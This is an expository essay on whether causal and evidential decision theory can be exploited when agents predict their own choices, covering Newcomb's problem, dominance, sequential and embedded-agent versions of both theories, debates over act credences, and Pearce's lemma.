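# Can evidential or causal decision theory be exploited when agents predict their own choices?

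## Two ways to value an act, and two kinds of exploitation

Causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) both tell an agent facing uncertainty to choose an act with the highest expected value, but they calculate that value differently. CDT values an act by what it would cause, while EDT values it by how good things are likely to be given that the agent performs it. The two theories usually give the same answer. The exceptions arise when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. The best-known examples involve a predictor, which forecasts the agent's choice and sets the payoffs based on that forecast before the agent chooses.

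Agents also predict their own behavior. Someone considering a year's gym membership has a view about how often she will go, and that view affects whether the membership is worth buying. Such predictions can lead to two kinds of trouble. First, an agent's beliefs about its own conduct may justify an act that better reasoning would reject. Second, someone who knows the agent's decision theory and its predictions about itself may design offers that it accepts at a predictable loss.

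### The two formulas

Both theories use acts, states, payoffs and credences. An act is something the agent can do at will. A state is a way the world might be, described in enough detail that the act and the state together determine everything the agent cares about. A payoff measures how much the agent wants the result. Most examples in the literature use money and assume that each extra dollar is worth as much as the last. A credence is the agent's probability for a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

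P(S) is the agent's credence in a state S. P(S | A) is its credence in S on the supposition that it performs act A, usually defined as P(S and A) divided by P(A). The agent's act credence is P(A), its credence that it will perform A.

EDT weights each payoff by the credence in the state given the act:

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × payoff(A, S)

CDT uses only states that the act cannot influence, written K, and weights them by plain credences:

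U(A) = Σ P(K) × payoff(A, K)

The choice of states matters, as the case of a student deciding whether to study shows. She reasons that she will either pass or fail, that studying is no fun in either case, and that she should therefore not study. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, assigns values to the outcomes. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studied and 5 if she didn't, while failing is worth −8 if she studied and −2 if she didn't. She estimates her chance of passing at 0.9 if she studies and 0.2 if she doesn't. EDT's formula gives 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying.

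Because studying influences whether I pass, CDT can't use "pass" and "fail" as states. It needs states that describe how passing depends on studying, such as "I pass either way", "I pass only if I study" and "I fail either way". With credences of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 in those states, CDT's formula also gives 0.1 and −0.6. The philosopher David Lewis called such states dependency hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents this version of CDT alongside several others that normally agree with it.

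The causal formula arose from an objection Robert Stalnaker made in a letter of May 1972, published as Stalnaker (1980), *Letter to David Lewis*. He pointed out that an act can raise one's credence in a good state without helping to produce it, and wrote that only "an ostrich" would count that as a reason to act. He proposed replacing P(S | A) with the probability of the conditional "if I were to do A, S would come about". Lewis (1988), in *Causal decision theory*, likewise objected that EDT commends "managing the news" about matters the agent cannot control.

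### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the case on which the two theories disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and can take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the agent to take both. The agent knows all this, but not the forecast.

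| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the agent believes the predictor to be right 90% of the time, whichever choice it makes. EDT's values are:

- one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- both boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

So an agent following EDT takes one box. An agent following CDT has some credence q that the million is in the opaque box, and uses the same q for both acts because the act cannot change the contents. Taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × q and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000, so the agent takes both.

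The agent's expectations about its own choice affect these values through q. An agent that thinks it equally likely to take one box or both has q = 0.5, and values taking one box at $500,000 and taking both at $501,000. An agent sure of taking both has q = 0.1, and the values drop to $100,000 and $101,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more in either case, and the difference is the same for any q, so no belief about its own choice can change what a CDT agent does in Newcomb's problem. In many other predictor cases, such beliefs can change what the agent does.

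EDT's answer depends on the predictor's accuracy. If the predictor is right with probability a, taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000 × a, and taking both has an expected value of $1,001,000 − $1,000,000 × a. EDT recommends taking one box when a exceeds 0.5005. In Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), Nozick reviewed letters from *Scientific American* readers and reported that many had worked out this threshold. He added that it assumes utility is linear in money. The threshold is close to 0.5 because $1,000 is small compared with $1,000,000. If the transparent box held $500,000, the threshold would be 0.75.

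Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), stated the condition without assuming equal accuracy for both choices: EDT favours one box when the agent's credence in the million given one-boxing exceeds its credence given two-boxing by more than 0.001. A good predictor does not guarantee such a gap, because these are the agent's own credences. Ellery Eells argued that an agent who already knows the beliefs and desires behind its choice learns nothing more about the forecast from the choice. The two credences are then equal, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. The main replies to this "tickle defense", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, are that some agents lack that much self-knowledge and that the predictor may understand the agent's decision-making better than the agent does. Newcomb's problem, as usually told, assumes that the choice still gives the agent evidence about the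 forecast.

Philosophers also dispute whether anyone could ever face such a choice. José Luis Bermúdez has argued that none of the real-life situations proposed so far is a genuine Newcomb problem, and has challenged others to explain how a rational person could come to have the required conditional probabilities. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) responds with a detailed account of how a predictor could reach significant accuracy, and concludes that people could plausibly face a decision of this kind. That conclusion is easier to defend because a predictor only slightly better than chance would be enough.

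An ordinary prisoner's dilemma between similar people may also qualify. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a prisoner who is 80% confident that her partner will choose as she does. Each serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. Her expected sentence is 4 years given that she confesses and 2.4 years given that she stays silent, so EDT favours silence. But confessing shortens her sentence whatever her partner does, so CDT favours confessing.

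### Dominance and average winnings

The case for taking both boxes rests on dominance. An act is dominated if some alternative does better in every state the agent cannot influence. Taking one box is dominated because it earns $1,000 less than taking both in each column of the table. The textbook illustrates this with an imaginary friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wishes the agent well. She will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full, so the agent knows her advice without hearing it.

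One might resist the dominance argument by describing the states as "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", since neither act is better in both. Dominance reasoning would then be allowed only where each state has the same probability whichever act one chooses. Nozick rejected this rule because of a case in which a man doesn't know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that kills in one's thirties and also inclines its bearers to scholarship. The son would prefer an academic career, but picks baseball because choosing scholarship would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's choice changes what he should believe about his father, but not who his father is. Still, Nozick did not think the parallel alone settled Newcomb's problem. He wrote that anyone who offers such a parallel must also explain why Newcomb's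 problem seems less clear.

The argument for taking one box is that people who do so mostly leave with a million, while people who take both mostly leave with a thousand. Lewis, who favoured taking both, named the argument with the taunt "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" He replied that the million was never available to two-boxers, because the predictor had reserved it for people it expected to choose irrationally.

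In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells develops this answer with a variant in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. If blue-eyed people happen to take one box, they get rich even though they leave $1,000 behind every time. They are rich because they were lucky in their opportunities, and Wells says the same about people with whatever brain feature the predictor looks for. Winnings are a fair test only when agents get equal opportunities, as when a fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. Someone who pays $3,000 for that box when he could have it for nothing loses $2,000 on average, and only his choices are responsible for the loss.

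The comparison with eye colour is imperfect, because eye colour has nothing to do with how a person decides, and that is what the predictor in Newcomb's problem looks for. Defenders of CDT can concede that, before the forecast, it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still maintain that the act itself is irrational. But they can't force one-boxers to accept the excuse that the riches were reserved for the other choice. Lewis showed this by imagining a trusted predictor that promises the million for whichever choice EDT forbids. The promise would make that choice excellent evidence of a million, so EDT would recommend it, and the situation is therefore impossible. This means EDT agents can never knowingly pass up riches reserved for the other choice. Lewis concluded that the argument was a standoff.

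### Exploiting a theory and exploiting an agent

An agent can exploit its own decision theory by using its expectation of making a poor choice to justify that choice. Suppose a predictor puts $100 in a red box if it expects the agent to take red, and $1 in a blue box if it expects the agent to take blue. The other box stays empty, and the agent may take only one. If the agent trusts the predictor and is confident that it will take blue, it is also confident that blue holds $1 and red is empty, so CDT ranks blue first. If it were instead confident of taking red, CDT would rank red first. Both acts are therefore ratifiable, meaning that CDT still ranks each one best once the agent is confident of performing it. An EDT agent that trusts the predictor takes red, as long as it gives some credence to taking red. If that credence is zero, EDT's formula requires dividing by zero.

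Philosophers disagree about how free an agent is to believe what it likes about its own acts. Isaac Levi held that someone still deciding has no credences about what she will decide. If so, the red-and-blue reasoning could not start, but EDT would also lack a quantity its formula requires. James Joyce replied that a deliberating agent may have such credences, and that an agent who regards herself as free need not fit them to her earlier evidence about what she will do.

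*Prediction and Decision* (2026) uses an example to distinguish predicting an act from deciding on it. Neuroscientists have put a chip in a volunteer's brain that lets them control her. They tell her that they will send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them, so she predicts the walk without having decided on it. A decision also gives a person a view of her future, but that view rests on her reasons for acting. If beliefs about one's own acts can rest on reasons in this way, the usual requirement to follow the evidence may not rule out the agent's confidence in blue.

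The other possibility is that someone else exploits the agent. In this sense, an agent is exploited when following its theory leads it to accept an expected or certain loss that it could have refused at no cost. Newcomb's problem does not meet this definition, because an agent that takes both boxes leaves with at least $1,000 more than it brought. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) observes that charging admission doesn't change this, since a CDT agent facing a nearly infallible predictor can foresee the empty box and won't pay more than $1,000 to play.

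The objection that followers of a theory earn less than followers of a rival is too easy to make, because for any theory one can invent a problem that pays people simply for following a different one. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that this construction provides no general way to make an agent give up money it could have kept. The option of refusing also weakens the complaint about unequal opportunities, since the agent could have kept its money whatever the predictor had done. In practice, few people have a reason to set up Newcomb's problem, because its predictor gives money away, whereas anyone who can profit from an agent's decision theory has a reason to look for such agents.

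An expected loss is a result that is worse on average than refusing. EDT and CDT differ on which probabilities should weight that average. The usual method uses credences conditional on the act, as a bystander would after watching the agent accept. But as Wells points out, an expected return calculated that way is the act's value according to EDT, so a defender of CDT can object that the accusation of exploitability presupposes EDT.

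That objection doesn't apply to a sure loss, which occurs however the uncertain facts turn out and however they are weighted. Philosophers call an arrangement that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. In the textbook kind, the victim's credences are incoherent. Someone who gives probability 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain will pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one paying $1 if it rains and the other $1 if it doesn't, and will lose 20 cents whether or not it rains. A Dutch book against CDT or EDT can 使用 a sequence of choices instead, even when the agent's credences are coherent. An agent that practises sophisticated choice first predicts its later choices, then picks the best present act given those predictions. It may pay today to avoid what it expects to do tomorrow, even though it would have lost nothing by declining every offer.

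## How an agent's forecast of its own choices enters the calculation

An agent's beliefs about its own acts can affect a decision in two ways. The outcome of an act now depends on what the agent does later, so it may have to predict its later choices before it can value the present one. Its acts can also be evidence about something it can't see, such as a predictor's forecast. The need to predict later choices arises even when no act is evidence of anything.

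### Planning through a decision tree

A decision tree shows a series of choices. It branches at choice nodes, where the agent picks an option, and at chance nodes, where the agent learns something about the world. Each path ends in a payoff.

*Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity* (Siniscalchi, 2010) uses a decision tree about an urn of 90 amber, blue and green balls. In a version with dollar payoffs, someone draws a ball without showing it to the player. She can take a safe option that pays $50 if the ball is amber or blue, or wait. If she waits and the ball is not green, she learns this and then bets on amber or blue, winning $100 if she is right. A green ball pays nothing whether or not she waits. Suppose she knows that the urn holds 30 amber, 20 blue and 40 green balls.

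Backward induction solves the tree from its end:

1. At the last choice, the player knows that the ball is one of the 50 that are not green. Betting on amber is worth 30/50 × $100 = $60 and betting on blue is worth $40, so she will bet on amber.
2. Reaching that choice is therefore worth $60 to her.
3. At the first choice, the chance that the ball is not green is 50/90. Waiting is worth 50/90 × $60 = $33.33, and the safe option is worth 50/90 × $50 = $27.78. She waits.

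Someone who reasons like this practises sophisticated choice. A myopic player instead takes the first step of the plan that seems best now, without asking whether she will carry out the rest. Both players wait and bet on amber here, because the plan that is best at the start is still best after the draw. Siniscalchi notes that sophisticated and myopic choice always agree for anyone who maximises expected utility and updates her probabilities in the standard way. This result assumes that the player's acts are not evidence about the ball.

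A small change to the urn produces a conflict. The player now knows only that 30 balls are amber, and the other 60 could be blue and green in any proportion. A green ball pays $100 whether she waits or not. She is cautious and values each option by its lowest expected payoff across all possible mixes of balls.

| | Value at the start | Value once she knows the ball is not green |
|---|---|---|
| Wait, then bet on blue | $66.67 | $0 |
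| Take the safe option | $50 | no longer available |
| Wait, then bet on amber | $33.33 | $33.33 |

Betting on blue looks good at the start because blue and green together make up 60 of the balls, whatever the split. Once the player has ruled out green, the worst case is that there are no blue balls. A myopic player waits, intending to bet on blue, and then bets on amber, which completes the plan she ranked last. A sophisticated player predicts this and takes the safe option. A resolute player would wait and bet on blue as planned. The economist Robert Strotz, who introduced the sophisticated approach, described it as choosing "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow".

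Nobody can directly observe a person's beliefs about her future choices, but Siniscalchi shows how to infer them from the decision trees she prefers. If the player prefers a tree with only the blue bet to one with only the amber bet, but values a tree with both no more than the amber-only tree, then she must expect to bet on amber when both are available. She would also pay up to $16.67 to remove the amber bet in advance, since that would raise the value of her best course from $50 to $66.67.

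An agent can be uncertain about what she will choose. In the original urn, where the mix is known, a player might think there is a 10% chance that she will slip and bet on blue. She then values the second choice at 0.9 × $60 + 0.1 × $40 = $58. That makes waiting worth $32.22, so she still waits. If she thought she was more likely to bet on blue than on amber, she would do better to take the safe option.

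### A model that includes the agent

*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (Everitt, Leike and Hutter, 2018) extends both theories to agents that act repeatedly and whose acts may be evidence. At each step the agent performs an act a and receives an observation e with payoff u(e). The history h is the list of acts and observations so far. A hidden state s, which the agent never sees directly, may influence both what it does and what it observes. The hidden state could be an infection, for example, or the contents of Newcomb's opaque box.

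The agent's beliefs form a single probability distribution μ, which multiplies together three kinds of factor:

μ(s, h) = μ(s) × Π μ(aᵢ | s, hᵢ) × μ(eᵢ | s, hᵢ, aᵢ)

Here hᵢ is the history before step i, and Π means multiplying over all steps. The factor μ(aᵢ | s, hᵢ) is the self-model, which gives the probability of the agent's own act in each hidden state.

The self-model turns an act into evidence, as in the following case with one choice. A parasite makes its hosts fond of cats. An agent has a 50% chance of being infected and must decide whether to pet a kitten. According to its self-model, it pets the kitten with probability 0.8 if infected and 0.2 if healthy. Petting has utility 1 and infection has utility −10.

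By Bayes' rule, the probability of infection is (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8 given petting and 0.2 given not petting. EDT therefore values petting at 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and not petting at −2, so it recommends leaving the kitten alone. CDT keeps the probability of infection at 0.5 for both acts, so it values petting at −4 and not petting at −5, and recommends petting.

For longer problems, Everitt and colleagues fix a last step, after which the agent cares about nothing, and work backwards from it. The agent's policy π says what it does after each history. The value of an act is the expected payoff at the next observation plus the value of continuing with π. There are three ways to work out the probability of that observation:

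- Evidence from the next act: V(h, a) = Σₑ μ(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]
- Evidence from the whole future policy: V(h, a) = Σₑ μ(e | h, a, π from the next step on) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]
- Causal intervention: V(h, a) = Σₑ μ(e | h, do(a)) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

V(h, a, e) is the value of the act that π prescribes next, and everything after the last step has value zero. Judea Pearl's notation do(a) means setting the act from outside, so that the act gives no information about what would normally have led to it.

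In all three versions, the agent adopts a policy only if each step will still be the best one when the agent reaches it, which is called sophisticated choice. This rule also stops the whole-policy agent from trying to prevent rain by planning to do something wildly out of character if it rains. If it did rain, the agent would usually prefer some other act, so it can't count on following the plan.

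EDT has two versions because the agent can treat either its next act or its whole policy as evidence about the hidden state. CDT has only one. Intervening on an act removes the self-model's factor for that act from the calculation, so the act tells the agent nothing about s. The same happens when the agent intervenes on its later acts. Those acts can still affect later observations, but the probabilities of all possible later observations add up to 1, so they drop out of the prediction for the next one. Whether the agent intervenes on one act or on the entire policy, the result is

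μ(e | h, do(a)) = Σₛ μ(s | h) × μ(e | s, h, a)

The history h still contains the agent's past acts, so a CDT agent, like an EDT agent, learns about the hidden state from what it has already done. The CDT agent ignores only the evidence from acts it has not yet performed.

CDT's advice depends on which uncertainty the modeller assigns to the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues show that one can always rewrite the model with a single hidden state and treat all uncertainty as chance in the environment. This doesn't change the probabilities of acts and observations or the choices of either evidential version, but it makes CDT agree with the next-act evidential version. They describe how to divide uncertainty between the hidden state and the environment as an open question.

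A version of Newcomb's problem shows how an agent's forecast of its later choice affects an earlier one. Before the prediction, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that will cost it a further $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The predictor is right 99% of the time. An EDT agent expects to take one box even without the contract. It values refusing at $990,000 and signing at $700,000, so it refuses. A CDT agent expects to take both boxes if it refuses, and values refusing at $501,000. If it signs, taking one box becomes the better act, and the predictor would foresee this. The agent therefore values signing at $700,000 and signs.

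The $501,000 comes from a 50% credence that the million is in the box. But an agent that knows it will take both boxes, and trusts the predictor, should put that credence at 1%, which makes refusing worth only $11,000. The figures differ because the agent's policy settles its later act in the recursion, while the self-model still assigns equal probability to taking one box and taking two. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and accept it, partly because their formulas require every act to have positive probability. The agent signs either way, but it would pay at most $499,000 to do so with the model's credence, and up to $989,000 if it believed its own forecast.

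### Whether to see the doctor

The next-act and whole-policy versions of EDT make different recommendations in an extended parasite case. The agent is again infected with probability 0.5. It first decides whether to see a doctor, which costs 4 and prevents any illness. Its self-model assigns a 50% chance to going whether or not it is infected, so this choice alone is no evidence of infection.

A healthy agent that doesn't go always meets a kitten. An infected agent that doesn't go has a 20% chance of meeting one, and otherwise falls ill at once and loses 10. An agent that meets a kitten can pet it and gain 1, and the self-model again gives petting a probability of 0.8 if the agent is infected and 0.2 if it is healthy. An infected agent that meets a kitten still falls ill afterward.

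Both evidential versions would leave the kitten alone. Among agents that skip the doctor, meet a kitten and don't pet it, 1 in 21 has the parasite, so the expected loss from not petting is 10/21, or about 0.48. Petting would be evidence of infection, and its expected loss would be about 3.44.

The next-act version takes the chance of falling ill at once to be 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. It values skipping the doctor at

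0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) = −30/7 ≈ −4.29

Seeing the doctor is worth −4, so the agent goes.

The whole-policy version also conditions on what the agent would do at the second step. A healthy agent leaves the kitten alone with probability 0.8. An infected agent acts as the policy prescribes with probability 0.44. Part of this, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, comes from meeting a kitten and not petting it. The remaining 0.4 comes from agents that fall ill at once. They still make a second choice, which has no effect on anything, and the model gives them a 50% chance of making it as the policy says. The probability of infection drops from 0.5 to 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.8) = 11/31, and the chance of falling ill at once drops to 10/31. Skipping the doctor is now worth

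10/31 × (−10) + 21/31 × (−10/21) = −110/31 ≈ −3.55

This is better than −4, so the agent stays at home.

| | Skip the doctor | See the doctor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the next act | −4.29 | −4 | see the doctor |
| Evidence from the whole policy | −3.55 | −4 | skip the doctor |
| Causal intervention | −4.40 | −4 | see the doctor |

The causal agent would pet the kitten if it met one, and its value for skipping the doctor includes that pleasure.

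Everitt and colleagues say the two versions disagree because the whole-policy agent is reassured, before it has met a kitten, by what it would do with one. The arithmetic only partly supports this. If an agent that has already fallen ill were certain to make its idle choice as the policy says, infected agents would follow the policy with probability 0.84, slightly more often than healthy ones. Skipping the visit would then be worth about −5.12, and both evidential versions would go to the doctor. The disagreement disappears once the probability of the idle choice exceeds about 0.62. This probability matters because the formula counts every history that fits the policy, and a history without a kitten fits it however the agent would have treated one. The two versions can disagree, but in this case they do so because of the probability assigned to the idle choice, which makes no difference to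 anyone.

### Agents that learn to predict themselves

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use the next-act version for agents that learn about themselves and their surroundings together. Their embedded Bayesian agents spread their credence over "universes", which are complete hypotheses about what the agent will do and what it will observe, which may include the behaviour of other agents. An embedded agent changes its beliefs about the environment when it acts as well as when it observes something, whereas a standard Bayesian agent changes them only when it observes something.

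Suppose a prisoner and her twin must each confess or stay silent. She gives credence 0.5 to a universe in which each of them stays silent with probability 0.9, and 0.5 to one in which that probability is 0.1. Under her self-model, she stays silent with probability 0.5. If she stays silent, her credence in the first universe rises to 0.9, and her credence that her twin stays silent becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she confesses, her credence that her twin stays silent becomes 0.18.

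With the prison terms from the earlier prisoner's dilemma, she expects to serve 2.26 years if she stays silent and 4.1 years if she confesses, so she stays silent. A causal calculation keeps the probability of her twin's silence at 0.5 whichever she chooses. This gives 4.5 years for staying silent and 2.5 for confessing, so it favors confessing.

Meulemans and colleagues choose next-act evidence because it allows forms of cooperation that CDT rules out, and because it suits the large predictive models in current AI systems, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily support causal interventions. They set the whole-policy version aside because it is hard to formalise in their setting and less closely related to such models. Neither reason for choosing next-act evidence is relevant to whether a hostile party could exploit the agent, since the first concerns the benefits of meeting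 similar agents and the second is a matter of convenience.

The paper's ideal agent searches through all policies for the best one. The policy determines its later acts, so it doesn't use its self-model to forecast them, but its acts still count as evidence about the universe. A simpler agent, the one-step planner, chooses only its next act and uses its self-model to predict the later ones, like the urn player who allowed for a 10% chance of betting on the wrong colour. Over time the self-model comes to predict the planner's improvements, so its forecasts of later acts also improve. The paper proves that, under further assumptions, this agent's behaviour approaches that of an ideal planner.

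These results depend on what the paper calls a grain of truth, which means the agent must start with positive credence in the universe it inhabits, including its own way of choosing. The agent's predictions then converge to the true probabilities. The condition is hard to meet because the agent's choices depend on its initial credences, so changing those credences to include its way of choosing also changes how it chooses.

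In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove that such failures occur for a variant of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent. This variant predicts its acts and observations jointly. Meulemans and colleagues explain that its hypotheses cover only processes that a computer can approximate from below, and its own behaviour is not one of them. They construct wider classes of hypotheses that include the agents that use them.

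### Can someone who is still deciding have act credences?

The self-model assigns probabilities to the agent's present choice and to its later ones. Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn object only to probabilities for the present choice. Wlodek Rabinowicz (2002) points out in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* that most defenders of this view allow an agent to predict its later decisions, so the objection does not apply to sophisticated choice.

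A common way to measure credences is by bets. If someone will pay up to $45 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, her credence in rain is 0.45. Spohn argued in 1977 that this method fails for her credences about her own acts. Suppose act A is worth 0 to her and act B is worth 10. A ticket that costs 5 and pays 20 if she does A would give her a net gain of 15. That is more than B is worth, so she buys the ticket and does A. A ticket that costs 1 and pays 8 if she does A offers better odds, but its net gain is only 7. She would still prefer B and would lose the price of the ticket, so she refuses it.

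No credence in A explains this pattern, because anyone willing to pay a quarter of the prize should also be willing to pay an eighth. Her willingness to bet depends on whether the prize is large enough to change what she does. Rabinowicz notes that this reconstruction also assumes she is certain she will act rationally.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses bets to argue that act credences would leave decision theory with nothing to do:

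1. An agent prefers act a to act b. Someone offers a bet that pays a prize if the agent does a.
2. The agent can now combine either act with taking or refusing the bet. Doing a and taking the bet is the best combination at any price below the prize.
3. The agent's highest price for the bet is therefore the full prize. If credences are betting rates, the agent is certain of doing a.
4. Someone choosing between acts must regard each of them as a serious possibility. An agent certain of doing a does not regard b as one, so b was never really an option.
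5. The same holds in every choice. The only available acts are the ones the agent may rationally choose, and a rule for choosing among them never excludes anything.

Rabinowicz disputes the third step. An agent with any doubt that it will do a will not pay the full prize for a bet on a, since it could lose money and could not gain any. Being willing to do a and take the bet is not the same as being willing to take the bet alone. Levi answers that a deliberating agent controls both the act and the bet, so doing a and taking the bet is one of its options and leaves no room for doubt. He adds that an agent that must evaluate the bet without control over the act is no longer deliberating about that act.

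Levi's answer fits an agent that has already settled on its preference for a over b. But much deliberation happens while the agent is still working out which act is better, and at that stage the full prize is not obviously a fair price. The fourth step is doubtful too, because a diner can be certain that she won't order the most expensive wine on the list even though nothing prevents her from ordering it. Levi says that his conclusion depends on equating credences with betting rates. He allows that an agent could have act credences that play no part in calculating expected values, but calls them "a useless epiphenomenon". The betting arguments therefore give a good reason not to measure act credences by bets, but a weaker reason to think that nobody has them.

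In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Alan Hájek (2016) raises several objections to banning credences about one's own choices during deliberation. Someone may be 50% confident this morning that she will order red wine tonight. Under the ban, this credence disappears when she starts to think about the order and returns once she has decided, though she has received no evidence to justify either change. While still choosing, she can also judge that she is more likely to have red wine than to have red wine followed by port. And if a university raises its salary offer while someone is weighing two jobs, it seems natural for her to become more confident that she will accept it.

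Rabinowicz suggests how a defender of the ban could explain the vanishing credence. The person might keep it when she considers herself as an observer would, but be unable to use it when she chooses. This helps less with another of Hájek's objections, that the ban extends to other beliefs. If I am sure that my twin will choose as I do, any credence about his choice fixes one about mine, so I can't have either. The same is true of a predictor I regard as infallible. CDT then has no credence in the forecast to put into its formula, so it can't value the acts.

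A fallible predictor causes similar trouble if we stipulate too much about its accuracy. Rabinowicz shows that conditional probabilities in both directions between an act and another event can determine the act's probability. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 90% of the time given either choice, and the agent also makes the predicted choice 90% of the time given either forecast. Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box and q the probability that the predictor expects it. Then p = 0.1 + 0.8q and q = 0.1 + 0.8p, so p and q must both be 0.5.

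Levi accepts the consequence and concludes that Newcomb's problem, described this way, is not a proper decision problem. He thinks this also removes the conflict between CDT and the standard form of EDT. Rabinowicz replies that EDT can do without act credences if it takes the credence in each outcome given each act as basic, instead of calculating it by dividing by P(A).

James Joyce agreed that reasoning of the form "I am likely to do A, so I should do A" is always a mistake, but he saw no need to ban act credences to prevent it. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes him pointing out that an act's probability does not enter the calculation of its own expected utility or any other act's. This is true of EDT as long as the conditional credences stay fixed. CDT's formula doesn't include P(A) either, but it does include P(K), the agent's credence in each state it can't influence.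 If K includes a predictor's forecast, an agent that trusts the predictor will base P(K) partly on what it expects to do, as in the case of the red and blue boxes. The agent's expectation that it will do A can then affect A's expected utility through its beliefs about the predictor, which allows the reasoning Joyce wanted to exclude.

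## Which acts can be justified by choosing the beliefs to fit

In a single choice with fixed payoffs, neither EDT nor CDT lets an agent justify just any act by adopting suitable beliefs about a predictor. Each theory has an exact test for whether an act would rank first, or tie for first, under some set of beliefs, and fewer acts pass CDT's test than EDT's.

Suppose a card lies face down, and the agent can bet on red, bet on black or pass.

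| | Card is red | Card is black |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $4 | $1 |
| Bet on black | $1 | $4 |
| Pass | $2 | $2 |

### One credence for every act

CDT uses the same credence p in red for all three rows. Betting on red is worth 1 + 3p dollars, betting on black is worth 4 − 3p dollars, and passing is worth $2. The two bets average $2.50 whatever p is, so at least one is worth $2.50 or more, and no credence makes passing best.

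Neither bet dominates passing, since each pays only $1 if the card is the wrong colour. But tossing a fair coin to decide which bet to make has an expected payoff of $2.50 whether the card is red or black. This mixture of the two bets does dominate passing. Battigalli (2026), in *Justifiability and Dominance*, uses the same payoffs to illustrate a general result, which for a single agent amounts to this:

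An act maximizes expected payoff under some credence over the states if and only if no other act or mixture of acts has a higher expected payoff in every state.

Game theorists call this Pearce's lemma, after a result in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection* (Pearce 1984). Battigalli notes that the statistician Abraham Wald had found a related result in the 1940s. Pearce's version covers finite sets of options. *Equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies* (Zimper 2005) extends it to some infinite sets, such as every price from $0 to $100.

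One direction is easy to prove. Suppose a mixture that gives each act B the weight m(B) beats act A in every state:

Σ m(B) × payoff(B, K) > payoff(A, K) for every K

Multiplying both sides by P(K) and adding over the states gives

Σ m(B) × U(B) > U(A)

The left side is a weighted average of the values of the acts in the mixture, so at least one of those acts is worth more than A. This holds for any credences, so A is never best. The mixture is only a step in the argument, so the agent doesn't need to be able to toss a coin.

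If the payoff for passing rises to $3, the coin toss no longer dominates passing. By the other direction of the lemma, some credence must then make passing best, and any credence in red between 1/3 and 2/3 does. Someone certain of the colour would still bet, so only uncertainty can justify passing.

*A Primer on Strategic Games* (Apt, 2011) gives a geometric proof that such a credence always exists. Each mixture has a list of numbers, its payoff minus A's in each state. These lists form a convex set, and if no mixture dominates A, no list in the set is positive in every entry. A flat boundary (a straight line when there are two states) therefore separates the set from the lists that are positive in every entry. The boundary's coefficients are never negative, and dividing them by their sum gives credences under which A is best.

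In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes dominates taking only the opaque box, so no credence can make one-boxing best for a CDT agent. A third act, usually omitted, is to take only the transparent box, which pays $1,000 in both states. This ties with taking both boxes if the opaque box is empty and falls $1,000,000 short if it is full. No act beats it in every state, so some credence must make it at least tied for best. Only certainty that the opaque box is empty does so, because any doubt makes taking both boxes better. Pearce also proved a version of the lemma for agents that give every state some probability. These agents can't justify an act if an alternative is at least as good in every state and better in one.

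### A separate credence for each act

Now suppose a predictor chose the card to make the agent lose. The agent believes that, whichever bet it makes, the card has a 90% chance of being the other colour. EDT values each bet at 0.1 × $4 + 0.9 × $1 = $1.30, so it recommends passing for $2. It would recommend this whenever the predictor's accuracy was above 2/3. CDT could never recommend passing for $2.

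EDT can do this because it uses different credences for different acts. If nothing constrains those credences, EDT can rank an act first exactly when the act's best payoff is at least as high as every rival's worst payoff. The proof, worked out here for a single agent, is short:

1. Suppose A meets the condition. Let the agent be certain of A's best state given A, and of each rival's worst state given that rival. Then V(A) is A's best payoff and each rival's value is its worst payoff, so A comes first.
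2. Suppose A fails the condition, so that some rival B has a worst payoff above A's best. V(B) can't be lower than B's worst payoff and V(A) can't be higher than A's best, so B beats A under any credences.

The credences in the first step are coherent because, if every act credence is positive, multiplying P(A) by any choice of P(K | A) gives a proper probability distribution.

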